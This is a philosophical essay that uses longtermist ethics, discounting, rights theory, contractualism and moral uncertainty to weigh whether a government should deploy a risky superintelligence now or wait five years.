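Thorstad's "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" describes three errors that make reducing existential risk look more valuable than it is. One is confusing the risk in a single period with the total risk over all periods. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that if the Earth can support another 10¹⁶ lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. This is correct if the reduction is in the total risk over the next billion years. But for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be about two in a million. Many longtermists estimate this century's risk at 15 to 20%, around 100,000 times higher. So a reduction that sounds tiny may require enormous improvements in every later century, and most of those improvements are beyond our control.

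Another mistake is to value work on one danger while ignoring the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its original level. On their most favourable estimates of that risk, the programme costs $0.125 to $5 for each year of life it saves. If the total extinction risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to $50 to $200, or to $250 to $1,000 if the programme lowers the risk only in this century. The best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life. But if the total risk is 1% per century, a programme that lowers the risk only in this century costs $13 to $50 per year of life, which again looks better than health spending.

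Longtermists also sometimes treat the number of people a region could support as the number who will live there. If birth rates stay low, the future population could be thousands of times smaller than the estimate for Earth. Even if civilisation expands, the speed of settlement matters. In a model by Christian Tarsney, humanity starts to settle the stars after a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light. A stylised programme to reduce extinction risk then does more good than health spending if the later extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad also assumes that settlers take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on to a star five light years away, which lowers that threshold to about 0.15%.

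Correcting these mistakes greatly weakens the argument for a very long delay, but a five-year wait needs much less justification. If 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born, a four-point reduction in extinction risk preserves between 800 million and 1.2 billion expected future lives. Even if later dangers halved these figures, they would still exceed the 310 million deaths during the wait. Waiting also avoids 328 million expected deaths among existing people. If everyone's life counts equally and people born later would live as long as those now alive, the total view still favours waiting.

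### Three reasons for discounting

Economists usually give less weight to costs and benefits the later they come. A standard formula for the yearly discount rate on money combines three reasons:

*discount rate = δ + M + η × g*.

Here *δ* is pure time preference, *M* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of income per person, and *η* measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. One of Jones's examples uses logarithmic utility, which sets *η* to 1, so 2% growth adds two percentage points to the rate.

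The growth term applies to money but not to lives. A dollar does less for rich descendants than for us, but an illness hurts them just as much, and they may lose more by dying if they would have lived longer. The growth term therefore doesn't justify giving less weight to the extinction of later generations.

Pure time preference does make future lives count for less. At 1% a year, one life now counts as much as about 145 lives in 500 years (1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145). A king in 1526 using this rate would have preferred saving one of his subjects to saving 144 people alive today. If population and quality of life stay constant, all future years together are worth only about 100 present years at this rate. The four-point reduction is then worth about four years, even if humanity would survive for billions of years. The loss from a five-year delay could be larger, so waiting is no longer clearly better.

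Many philosophers find such discounting hard to justify, since a person's birth date seems irrelevant to how much their suffering matters. Some recent defenders appeal to partiality, arguing that we may owe more to our own children than to strangers, and perhaps more to the next few generations than to remote ones. This might justify extra concern for our grandchildren, but not a constant discount rate. At 1% a year, people born in 500 years count about 2.7 times as much as people born in 600 years, though we have no closer relationship with either group.

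Discounting for the chance of extinction is much less controversial, because a benefit in 500 years is worth nothing if nobody is alive to enjoy it. A 20% risk per century corresponds to about 0.22% a year. Thorstad suggests that critics of longtermism could rely on this uncertainty instead of pure time preference. But the formula for the expected number of further centuries already includes the chance of extinction, so discounting those centuries for it again would count the same risk twice.

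### How the threat of extinction affects patience

The chance of extinction may also change how much people are willing to invest in preventing it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models people who face a yearly risk *m* of dying individually and a yearly risk *M* of dying because everyone does. A selfish person treats both risks alike and discounts the future at about *m + M*. Someone who cares about their whole family line discounts it at about *m + M − b*, where *b* is the birth rate, because children can enjoy what their parents don't live to see. In a family line of constant size, births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, which kills the children too, so the discount rate is about *M*.

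Suppose the individual risk is 1% a year and the extinction risk is 0.2%. The selfish person discounts at 1.2% and the person who cares about the family line at 0.2%. If both come to believe that the extinction risk is 1%, their rates rise to 2% and 1%. Both become less patient, but the proportional increase is much larger for the person who cares about the family line. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction gives people less incentive to invest in avoiding it, which might help explain why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

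This result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't test it on people's behaviour. The effect may be hard to detect, because many people are already far more impatient than the model requires. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which participants discounted the future at about 33% a year on average, a rate that another 0.8 percentage points would hardly change.

The paradox is also weaker when prevention can remove the danger. A safety programme that permanently lowered the extinction risk from 1% to 0.5% a year would lengthen humanity's expected future from about 100 years to 200 and make people more patient. The model is better at explaining why people might neglect one danger among many, since the other dangers would still threaten whatever they had saved.

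### Survival and flourishing

So far, every century after deployment has had the same value unless it was spent in a lock-in. The philosopher William MacAskill questions this in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from 2025. He separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future will be if it does:

*expected value = survival × flourishing*.

Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the value of the best future we could realistically achieve. MacAskill thinks flourishing may be very low even if people are rich and free. A society could prosper for millions of years, yet one serious moral error, such as mistreating digital minds, could lose most of the value it could have achieved.

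If survival is 90% and flourishing is 10%, the expected value is 9% of the best achievable future. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise this to 10%, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 90%. Waiting in the five-year case raises survival to 94% and the expected value to 9.4%. Deploying now would do as much good if the government also raised flourishing from 10% to about 10.4%.

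In the model, a bad lock-in is a loss nearly as great as extinction if the locked-in society achieves only a small share of what was possible. But on the total view, a lock-in with good lives is still better than extinction. This matters in the variant of the five-year case where waiting makes lock-in more likely.

In that variant, waiting raises the chance of lock-in from 4% to 7%. Suppose that a good transition is worth 1, a bad lock-in 0.1 and great suffering −1, and that survivors of a lesser catastrophe recover completely. If the future is so long that the five-year delay doesn't matter, waiting raises survival from 90% to 94% and lowers flourishing from 93.8% to 91.2%. The expected value rises from 84.4% to 85.7%.

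Once we include future generations, waiting is better unless a life in the lock-in is worth less than −0.33, which means that it is bad overall. Waiting was better only if a life in the lock-in was worth at least 54% of a life in freedom when we counted only people alive today. The threshold is much lower here because deaths during the wait matter little compared with a very long future.

A larger increase in the risk of lock-in could still reverse the result. If waiting raised the chance of lock-in by ten points and lowered the chance of a good transition by six, it would lower the expected value by about five points, despite making extinction less likely. A government that used the delay to build up its surveillance powers could therefore do more harm than good.

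One objection to MacAskill's model is that its results depend on the scale used to measure a future's value. On the total view, the best achievable future might contain trillions of times as many good lives as a prosperous future on Earth, which would make life on Earth look almost worthless by comparison. On a view where additional lives or pleasures add less and less value, a prosperous Earth might already achieve 90% of what is possible. If the chance of survival were also 90%, eliminating extinction risk would do as much good as making the future perfect.

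People also disagree about which future would be best. Someone who tries to improve flourishing by building what they believe are the right values into institutions or AI systems may lock those values in, and could be wrong about them. Preventing extinction is useful on more moral views and leaves later generations free to correct our errors, as long as those errors aren't locked in. This is a good reason to favour ways of improving the future that keep options open, such as preventing any one group from taking permanent control.

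Finding a policy that would raise flourishing by half a percentage point is also much harder than imagining such an increase. Nobody can measure the quality of the distant future, and even estimates of how much safety work reduces extinction risk are mostly guesses. Better values or institutions may offer a larger possible gain, but a government might still achieve more by trying to make survival more likely if it has a better idea of how to do that.

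Flourishing could also be negative, if futures of great suffering are likely enough or bad enough. A higher chance of survival would then lower the expected value, and on the total view the government would have to make the future better before it had any reason, for the sake of later generations, to make survival more likely.

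## Checking rights and duties that totals leave out

An option can have the best total and still be wrong to choose. A surgeon who secretly killed one healthy patient to give five others the organs they needed would save four lives on balance, but nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong.

Some longtermists accept that rights limit what we may do, but think we may usually override them when enough value is at stake. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls this the Stakes Principle and tests it on an example by T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. To rescue him, we would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. With enough viewers, the total loss of enjoyment is greater than Jones's suffering, yet many people think we ought to rescue him however many are watching.

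Mogensen uses a chain of comparisons to argue that enough interrupted pleasures can be worse than Jones's pain. It is worse for many people to suffer slightly less than Jones than for Jones to suffer alone, worse still for even more people to suffer slightly less than that, and so on down to annoyed football fans. If "worse than" is transitive, interrupting the match is the worse outcome. Mogensen thinks duties and permissions are not transitive in this way. For example, you may risk your life to save a stranger instead of keeping a lunch date, and you may play video games instead of risking your life, but you may not miss the lunch to play video games.

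The example is a good reason to doubt that a large enough total always justifies a choice. But it compares a serious harm with trivial ones, whereas in the five-year case people could die under either option.

### Risk without consent

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a dangerous operation, but a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen their life. Someone who can expect to gain over a thousand years of life from deployment could still refuse a 10% risk of death, and the government would impose that risk on them anyway.

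A rule against ever imposing a risk of death without consent would be too strict. It would forbid commercial flights, which impose such a risk on everyone they pass over. It would also forbid both options in the five-year case, since waiting ends in deployment at a 6% risk. Barbara Fried makes a similar point about accident law in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*. She argues that, among acts that might harm others, asking whether an act is harmful can't separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. We also have to ask how large the risk is, who benefits and what the alternatives are.

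Immediate deployment does badly on these questions. Road accidents kill roughly 0.01% of Americans each year, and most of the people at risk also use the roads. A 10% risk from deployment is hundreds of times greater. Immediate deployment also isn't in everyone's interest, since the young and healthy do better if the government waits. A dying patient can agree to take an experimental drug that endangers nobody else, but can't accept the risk of deployment on behalf of the young.

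A worldwide vote would be fairer than a decision by one government. But a majority can't consent for those who vote no, and young children and future people couldn't take part. Waiting would at least leave time to hold a vote, which is a reason to wait even if the risk doesn't fall in the meantime.

A death may also be a more serious wrong if the risk of it was higher. Lazar (2017) argues in *Risky Killing* that riskier killings of innocent people are worse, other things being equal, because they show greater disrespect for the victims and do more to undermine their security. On this view, launching an AI that then killed everyone would be a worse violation of rights if the risk at launch had been 10% than if it had been 6%.

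### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

If the AI kills everyone, whoever deployed it has caused their deaths, whereas if the government waits and 310 million people die of disease and old age, it has apparently only failed to save them. Many people think causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Warren Quinn explains this by saying that the two conflict with different rights, and that the right against being harmed is much harder to override.

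The case for waiting is much stronger if deaths we cause count for more than deaths we fail to prevent. On the simple count used earlier, waiting must lower the risk by about 3.8 percentage points to make up for 310 million deaths during the wait. If causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one, a fall of 1.9 points is enough, and if it is ten times as bad, 0.4 points is enough.

But it isn't clear which deaths the government would be causing. If a company wants to deploy the AI and the government lets it, the government only allows the deployment. If the government forbids deployment, it stops the company from saving people who would otherwise die, and stopping a rescuer often seems closer to causing harm than to failing to help. A defender of waiting can compare the ban to stopping an ambulance that is about to drive through a crowd. The comparison seems right for the young,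 who are safer under the ban, but people who are already dying are like the patient in the ambulance and have more reason to object.

The distinction also creates a problem over long periods. In *The Paralysis Argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill point out that everyday actions have major consequences that nobody can foresee. Driving to a shop slightly changes the traffic, which changes when people meet and conceive, and eventually affects who kills whom in an accident. The drive causes some deaths and prevents others. If causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, the deaths it causes count for more, so we should apparently stay at home and do as little as possible. In the 2019 version, they find it most promising to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to benefit the long-term future.

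Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, suggests a less demanding solution. If an action doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against causing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. A drive to the shop may lead to deaths a century later, but beforehand it makes no particular person's prospects worse.

Deploying now doesn't qualify for this exemption. A healthy 20-year-old has a 10% chance of dying if the government deploys now and about 6.3% if it waits, counting both the AI and ordinary causes during the five-year wait. An elderly person with a 30% chance of dying during the wait has a 10% risk if the government deploys now and about 34% if it waits. Deploying now lowers the risk of death for anyone whose chance of dying during the wait is above about 4.3%, so these people have little reason to appeal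 to the constraint on their own behalf.

The exemption is harder to apply to people born into a bad lock-in, because the choice that led to the lock-in also led to their birth. If that choice raised nobody's risk in advance, the government has no special reason against causing their situation, though it still has the ordinary reason to prevent it. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, argues that the idea of harm can still guide long-term decisions. Part of her account compares people with how they were before, rather than with how they would otherwise have been. That comparison would cover someone in 2150 who falls ill from an engineered pathogen, but would not by itself cover someone born into the lock-in whose life never got worse.

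### Comparing complaints one at a time

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act, as in Finneron-Burns's argument about extinction. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, the philosopher Emma Curran explains that under contractualism people can object only to how a principle affects them personally, and we must compare their complaints one at a time. A hundred people's headaches therefore can't outweigh one person's death.

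*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) applies this approach to AI. A philanthropist can pay either for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or for research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all, and the research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation. But the treatment would spare each patient almost certain death, while the research would lower each citizen's risk of death by only one in two million. If we compare individuals' complaints one at a time, the philanthropist should treat the patients.

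This *ex ante* comparison considers each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. An *ex post* comparison considers the people who would actually suffer, whoever they turn out to be. If the citizens' risks were independent, as with many diseases, we could predict that about 50 more people would die without the research, and their complaints would be as strong as the patients'. But the AI catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die. There are 100 million possible deaths, and Curran discounts the complaint about each by 99.99995% because the research would change its probability so little. The patients therefore have the stronger complaints on the *ex post* comparison too.

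Some philosophers think we may add up weaker complaints if they are close enough in strength to the stronger ones. Curran tests whether they are close enough by asking whether you may refuse the smaller burden when accepting it would spare somebody else the larger one. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across the road, and there is a tiny chance that a car will hit him if he crosses. He has to help, so a tiny risk of death isn't close enough to a very likely death.

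Curran thinks the same reasoning applies to most attempts to improve the far future. We have so little control over it that anything we do changes each future person's prospects only slightly, so each has only a weak complaint. The enormous number of future people doesn't make any of these complaints stronger. She assumes for the sake of argument that the non-identity problem doesn't weaken their complaints, and that the number of future people is fixed. The second assumption excludes extinction, where the complaints would have to come from people who never exist.

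### Replies to Curran

Mogensen regards a strict *ex ante* view as too implausible to take seriously, because it implies that we should save one identified patient instead of vaccinating a whole population, even if the vaccine would save millions. An *ex post* view can avoid this result when people's risks are independent. But Curran describes a harder case for both views, in which a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. A government can either protect the city or pay to treat one dying patient. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, yet contractualism seems to favour treating the patient.

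Curran offers the contractualist two replies. The first is to judge a whole programme of disaster prevention instead of each project. If a government protected 10,000 such cities, each with an independent 0.05% risk, the chance that at least one volcano would erupt would be over 99%, so the programme would almost certainly save lives. Curran doubts that a programme for the far future could include enough projects for this. She also admits that the reply doesn't help a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone, unless contractualists allow some adding up. A useless project could also pass the test just by being part of a successful programme.

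Her other reply depends on why the chance of saving lives is small. An evacuation plan works if the volcano erupts, but eruptions are rare. Over a long enough period, the plan will probably save lives. Our chance of helping people in the far future is small because we can't reliably influence what happens to them, and a longer period doesn't change that.

This distinction is reasonable, but AI safety doesn't clearly belong on either side of it. A reliable way to shut down a dangerous system would resemble an evacuation plan. But if deployment happens only once, a longer period doesn't make the shutdown any more likely to save anyone. Curran herself suspects that no moral theory can consistently both keep many trivial complaints from outweighing the one person and let us attend to catastrophic risks.

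### Complaints in the five-year case

The government in the five-year case has far more influence than Curran's philanthropist, because waiting lowers the risk by four percentage points. The table applies her methods to people alive today.

| How we compare complaints | Complaints against waiting | Complaints against deploying now | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, *ex ante* | A patient sure to die during the wait loses about 1,260 expected years | A healthy 20-year-old loses 56 expected years | Deploy now |
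| One at a time, *ex post* | Up to 310 million deaths, each discounted by 10% | 8.2 billion possible deaths, each discounted by 96% | Deploy now |
| Adding up complaints close in strength, *ex post* | The equivalent of at most 310 million deaths | The equivalent of 328 million deaths | Nearly tied, with waiting slightly better |

If we compare complaints one at a time, the dying have the strongest, so the government should deploy now. This changes if we can add up complaints that are close enough in strength. Most people would think you may refuse a 4% risk of death even if accepting it would save a stranger, so the complaints of the 8.2 billion pass Curran's test. Adding them up brings back the near tie from the earlier count of deaths.

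A contractualist could also give more weight to complaints about being killed than to complaints about not being saved. But the dying patient's complaint is more than 22 times as strong as the 20-year-old's, so the extra weight would have to be very large to reverse the first two rows.

Later generations would have little reason to complain about the delay itself. In Curran's example, bringing progress forward by five years might do a great deal of good in total but would probably improve each person's life only slightly.

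### Rights of people who do not yet exist

The philosopher Annette Baier, in a passage quoted on the podcast *The Minefield*, thinks we can recognise the rights of future people even though they don't exist yet and we don't know who or how many they will be. She believes they differ from present people only in how little we know about them.

Baier's position is easiest to accept if future people have rights only when they exist. In Parfit's example of broken glass left in a wood, the child who steps on it a century later has a right not to be injured. Whoever left the glass violates that right, even though the child wasn't alive when it was left.

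The non-identity problem makes it harder to say that an oppressive lock-in harms the people born into it. But they may have a right to political freedom, and violating a right needn't leave anyone worse off. For example, a doctor who operates without consent violates the patient's rights even if the operation succeeds.

Parfit considered the objection that people who are glad to be alive might waive such rights. But being glad afterwards is different from giving permission. The patient may be glad to have recovered and still object to how the doctor treated them. People in the lock-in could be glad that they exist and still demand their freedom. It remains difficult to say whether the people who deployed the AI violated their rights, or whether only the regime does, by not freeing them when it could.

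These rights give no reason to prevent extinction, because people who never exist have no rights to violate. In the variant of the five-year case where waiting makes a bad lock-in more likely, future people's rights are a reason not to wait. Existing people's rights give reasons both for and against waiting, since extinction would kill them and a lock-in could take away their freedom for centuries.

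### Duties to make the future better

Longtermists can argue for a duty to future people without relying on the total view, by arguing that we should make future lives better while keeping the number of people the same. But the people living those better lives would be different from those who would otherwise have lived, so Mogensen thinks this argument depends on what we owe in non-identity cases.

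In Mogensen's example, Hiroko has an infection that would blind any child she conceives now. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers welfare and accepts that waiting would be better, but he doubts that she has to wait. She could permissibly have the blind child if the only alternative were no child, and she could permissibly have no child if the only alternative were a sighted one. So it would be surprising if choosing the blind child over the sighted one were wrong. He admits that two permissions like these don't always imply the third, but thinks the exceptions need an explanation.

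Harman's explanation is that waiting offers similar benefits without the harm. Mogensen objects that a doctor who can save only one of two patients needn't choose the one who would recover with less pain. The comparison is weak because both patients already exist and have a claim to help, whereas neither of Hiroko's possible children has a claim to be born.

Mogensen then argues that if Hiroko may make this choice once, she may make it repeatedly. The repeated choices could lower total welfare by any amount, so even an enormous difference in welfare needn't create a duty. But being permitted to do something once doesn't always mean being permitted to do it every time. You may sometimes decline to help a stranger even when helping would be only a small inconvenience, but it seems wrong to resolve never to help anyone. Parents may also have a freedom over their own families that governments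 don't have over the whole future.

Mogensen suggests that happy lives make the world better but that, much as on Pummer's view, we are only permitted to create them, not required to. This would explain why so much value might create no duty. In the five-year case, the welfare of future people could then make waiting permissible despite the deaths it allows, without making it a duty. We could still have a duty to prevent great suffering. But on Mogensen's view the permission is stronger the better each life would be, so an enormous happy future might seem to permit terrible sacrifices today. His suggestion still needs something like the right not to be killed, to limit what people may do for the sake of the future.

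### Future generations in law

Members of the United Nations adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. It defines future generations as those that do not yet exist and commits states to safeguard their needs and interests, including by planning for the long term and managing the risks of new technologies. It isn't a treaty, and it doesn't give anyone a right to sue.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court issued a more forceful decision in March 2021. A 2019 climate law allowed such high emissions until 2030 that people might have needed to make drastic cuts afterwards. The court found the law partly unconstitutional because it didn't specify the later cuts well enough and endangered the future freedom of the complainants, many of whom were young. The court said that unborn people have no individual basic rights yet, but that the state has a general duty to protect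 future generations. Young people who might spend centuries in a lock-in could make a similar argument about AI, and the non-identity problem wouldn't affect it because they are already alive.

A law on AI can protect future generations without mentioning them by making a catastrophe less likely. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Human extinction would far exceed both thresholds, but the definition gives no extra weight to the people who would never be born.

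## Deciding when moral views disagree

The moral views described so far give conflicting advice about the five-year case, and philosophers are unlikely to settle their differences before a government has to act. Officials may also be unsure which view is right. They might, for example, think the total view 30% likely to be right and a person-affecting view 50% likely. Philosophers call such probabilities *credences* and have proposed several ways of using them to choose an option. A few philosophers reply that we should do whatever the true moral view requires, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't know which view is true.

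### Following the most likely view

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare the methods using the example of Kira, who is choosing a meal and is unsure which animals matter morally. She would enjoy a pork pie most, linguine with clams a little less and lentil curry least.

| View | Kira's credence | Permitted dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
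| The welfare of vertebrates matters too | 30% | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or curry |

The simplest method is to follow the view with the highest credence. Kira would then order the pie, even though she is 60% sure that doing so is wrong. This method doesn't require her to compare one view's values with another's, but its answer depends on how finely she divides the views. Suppose someone has a 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it, and a 10% credence in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has only 9%, so they would follow egoism.

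Kira could instead choose the option that is most likely to be permissible. That is the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible, and the number of versions of each view no longer matters. However, neither method takes into account how much is at stake. Ordering the curry would deprive Kira of only a little pleasure, while the other dinners might involve a serious wrong.

### Weighing views by probability and stakes

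In *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue that we should treat moral doubt the way we treat everyday risks. People lock their bicycles even if the chance of theft on any given day is below 5%, because losing a bicycle is much worse than turning a key. Similarly, when moral views disagree, we should multiply the value each view gives an option by our credence in that view, then add up the results. We should do this for every option and choose the one with the highest total.

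This method is attractive mainly because it accounts for both how likely a view is to be right and how much the choice matters if it is. Its main fault is that a view with very high stakes can determine the choice even if we think that view is almost certainly false.

In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) show that this tends to happen with the total view when populations are large. In one of their examples, 7 billion people could each give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to lower the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity survives, it is expected to last another million years, with 7 billion people born each century.

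- The sacrifice uses up as much welfare as 7 million lives contain (7 billion × 0.001).
- It preserves 700 million expected future lives (70 trillion ÷ 100,000).

On a person-affecting view that ignores future people, the sacrifice is a net loss of 7 million lives. On the total view, it is a net gain of 693 million, which is 99 times as large. Someone with a 2% credence in the total view and 98% in the person-affecting view should support the sacrifice, because the gain weighted by credence is about 13.9 million lives (0.02 × 693 million) and the weighted loss is about 6.9 million (0.98 × 7 million). The two are equal at a 1% credence in the total view.

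What is at stake on the total view grows with the number of future people, while on most rival views it stays below some limit. If the total view has any credence above zero, it will prevail when the population is large enough.

The same calculation for the five-year case, at the high death rate in Bostrom's timing model, shows that waiting deprives each existing person of 94 expected years of life, or about 770 billion in all. Under the total view, this loss still counts, but so do the later lives preserved by reducing the risk by four percentage points. The table assumes that 8.2 billion later people would be alive at any time.

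| How long humanity lasts after success | Years of later life that waiting preserves | Credence in the total view needed to favour waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 328 billion | No credence is high enough |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 trillion | 24% |
| 100,000 years | 33 trillion | 2.4% |
| 1 million years | 328 trillion | 0.24% |

At the actual death rate, both views favour waiting, so there is no conflict to resolve.

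Greaves and Ord add the qualification that the stakes also grow without limit on critical-level views. A 40% credence in the total view and a 10% credence in a critical level of 10 together have the same effect as a 50% credence in a critical level of 2. This makes little difference if later people would live well. But if their lives would be mediocre, or if someone gives a lot of credence to a high critical level, the method could favour a smaller population. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* argues that the real background population may be large enough to make the average view behave like a critical-level view, so the average view can favour the same choices as the total view here.

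In *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, Rozendal (2019) points out that asymmetric views have unlimited stakes too. In the earlier example with 80 billion good later lives and 1 billion bad ones, the total view values the future at 3,180 billion and a strict asymmetry values it at −20 billion. Survival has the higher expected value if credence in the total view is above about 0.6%. A population a thousand times larger multiplies both values by a thousand, so the threshold stays the same and the total view gains no further advantage over the asymmetric one. More misery in that future would raise the threshold.

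### Views without a common scale

The method can add up the views' values only if they are in the same units. Greaves and Ord compare four people at a welfare level of 50 with sixteen people at 25. The smaller group is better by 25 on the average view, and the larger group is better by 200 on the total view. With a 50% credence in each view, the method favors the larger group. But multiplying all the average view's values by a million wouldn't change how it ranks populations, and the method would then favor the smaller group. Nothing in the average view determines which scale to use.

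Some moral views overlap enough to provide a common unit for comparing them. An extra year of life for someone alive today has value on both the total view and a view that counts only existing people, and the calculations above assume that it has equal value on each. That assumption seems natural for these two views, but a common unit is harder to find for contractualism or an absolute ban on killing.

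Another approach is to rescale each view's values so that all views have the same spread, which gives them equal weight before credence is taken into account. If we rescale using only the two options being compared, the option favoured by views with more combined credence wins, however many people might live later. If we use a wider set of options, the total view can still prevail, but Greaves and Ord find that this depends heavily on the details. A government could therefore reach either answer from the same credences, depending on how it scales the values.

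In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that the method for deciding between moral views should depend on the information available. They say we should weigh values only if the views provide numbers that we can compare with each other. This is sensible, but officials must still judge whether a particular comparison is legitimate.

### Small probabilities of enormous values

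There are about 10¹⁹ insects on Earth, more than a billion for every human. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that insects can suffer might conclude that nearly all their time and money should go to helping insects. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses a similar example to illustrate *fanaticism*, in which tiny chances of enormous value determine every decision.

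Forecasts about space have the same effect. If humanity could have 10³⁶ descendants in the Milky Way, an action with a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of bringing this about is worth a trillion expected lives. Even at 1% credence in the total view, the action is worth 10 billion expected lives, which is more than the number of people alive and would outweigh any ordinary reason for building a hospital.

Greaves and Ord accept that such results may count against the method. They compare the results to *Pascal's mugging*, in which an unarmed stranger promises any reward you name in return for your wallet. However small the chance that he is telling the truth, a large enough promise makes handing it over worthwhile in expectation. But people rightly insure their homes against fires with a less than 1% chance of happening, so we shouldn't ignore every small probability. Greaves and Ord think nobody who knows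 the debate should put the combined credence of the total and critical-level views much below 1%, which makes their extinction example more like insurance than the mugging.

Every way of avoiding fanaticism has a drawback. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty is reckless, timid or intransitive. Under a reckless approach, tiny probabilities of huge values determine the choice. Under a timid one, it is sometimes wrong to accept a slightly lower chance of success, however large the gain. An intransitive one can rank options in a circle, as the two-tier view did with Tom, Dick and Harry.

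The five-year case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, since the change in risk is four percentage points. A future of 100,000 years on Earth is enough to favour waiting, even with quite a low credence in the total view. A government can leave galaxies out of the calculation and reach the same answer. It would have more reason to worry if a policy looked good only when they were included.

### Bargaining in a moral parliament

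Bostrom (2009) proposed imagining a parliament to which each moral view sends delegates in proportion to its probability. Newberry and Ord specify some of the rules. Before voting, the delegates may trade votes and propose new options. The delegates believe that an option with 10% of the votes will have a 10% chance of winning, which gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small groups. The option with the most votes actually wins, so an option that hardly anyone supports can't be chosen by lottery. Kira's delegates would probably agree on the curry, since none of them strongly objects to it.

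The parliament's main advantage is that it allows compromise without a common scale. A view on which everything is enormously important gets no extra seats. The main fault is that the outcome depends on unsettled details of the procedure. Voting can also produce cycles. With three views of equal credence, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the bargaining precise with a formula from economics. For two views with credences *p₁* and *p₂*, the best option is the one with the highest value of

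*(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂*.

Here *u₁* and *u₂* are the values the two views assign to the option, and *d₁* and *d₂* are the values they assign to the outcome if bargaining fails. It is unclear what failed bargaining would mean within one person. A simple choice is to set *d₁* and *d₂* to the value each view assigns to its worst option.

With that choice, if there are only two options and the views disagree about them, the formula yields a lottery weighted by credence. A government with a 30% credence in a view that favours waiting would have a 30% chance of waiting, however much was at stake. Leaving the fate of humanity to a lottery is hard to defend, though a parliament that ended in an ordinary vote would avoid this.

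A third option makes compromise possible. Suppose one view values three options at 1, 0.7 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.7 and 1. The formula then selects the middle option for any credence in the first view between 30% and 70%. In the five-year case, the middle option could be the earlier example of a one-year wait, during which the risk falls from 10% to 7%. Even at the high death rate, the view that counts only existing people ranks this option first, and it achieves three of the four percentage points of risk reduction that the total view favors. The formula selects the one-year wait if the credence in the existing-people view is at least 25% and the rest is in the total view.

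Bundling decisions also helps. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone deciding whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to donate to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. One moral view gives most weight to the donation, and the other to the killing. If the two views bargain over each decision separately, the formula recommends tossing a coin both times. If they bargain over both together, it recommends following each view on the decision to which that view gives most weight. A government could similarly combine a delay with generous funding for research on ageing, which would compensate some of the people who stand to lose from the delay. But it has to decide how much to include in the bundle, and the formula's recommendation may depend on that choice.

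Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of the weighing method. One of their reasons is that the bargaining formula rates dividing a charitable budget between two causes no better than tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole sum, which few people who like to divide their donations would accept. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss dividing donations in proportion to credence in each moral view, and report that some philanthropists already do something like this. Governments can divide a research budget this way, but they must either launch a superintelligence or not.

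### Not knowing the long-run effects

All the methods that use stakes need some estimate of each option's consequences. Even a drive to the shop, as in the paralysis argument, has distant effects that nobody can predict. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that this simple kind of ignorance is harmless. We have no more reason to think that driving will lead to a future tyrant than that staying at home will, so the two possibilities cancel out in expectation.

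*Complex cluelessness* is more serious. It arises when we have some reasons to expect much better long-run effects from one option, other reasons to expect them from the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. *Summary of Cluelessness by Hilary Greaves* quotes Greaves's example of malaria nets. A net may give a child another sixty years of life, but saving children also changes the size of the population for decades. The effects on everyone else could be larger than the benefit to the child, and there are reasonable arguments both that these effects are good and that they are bad.

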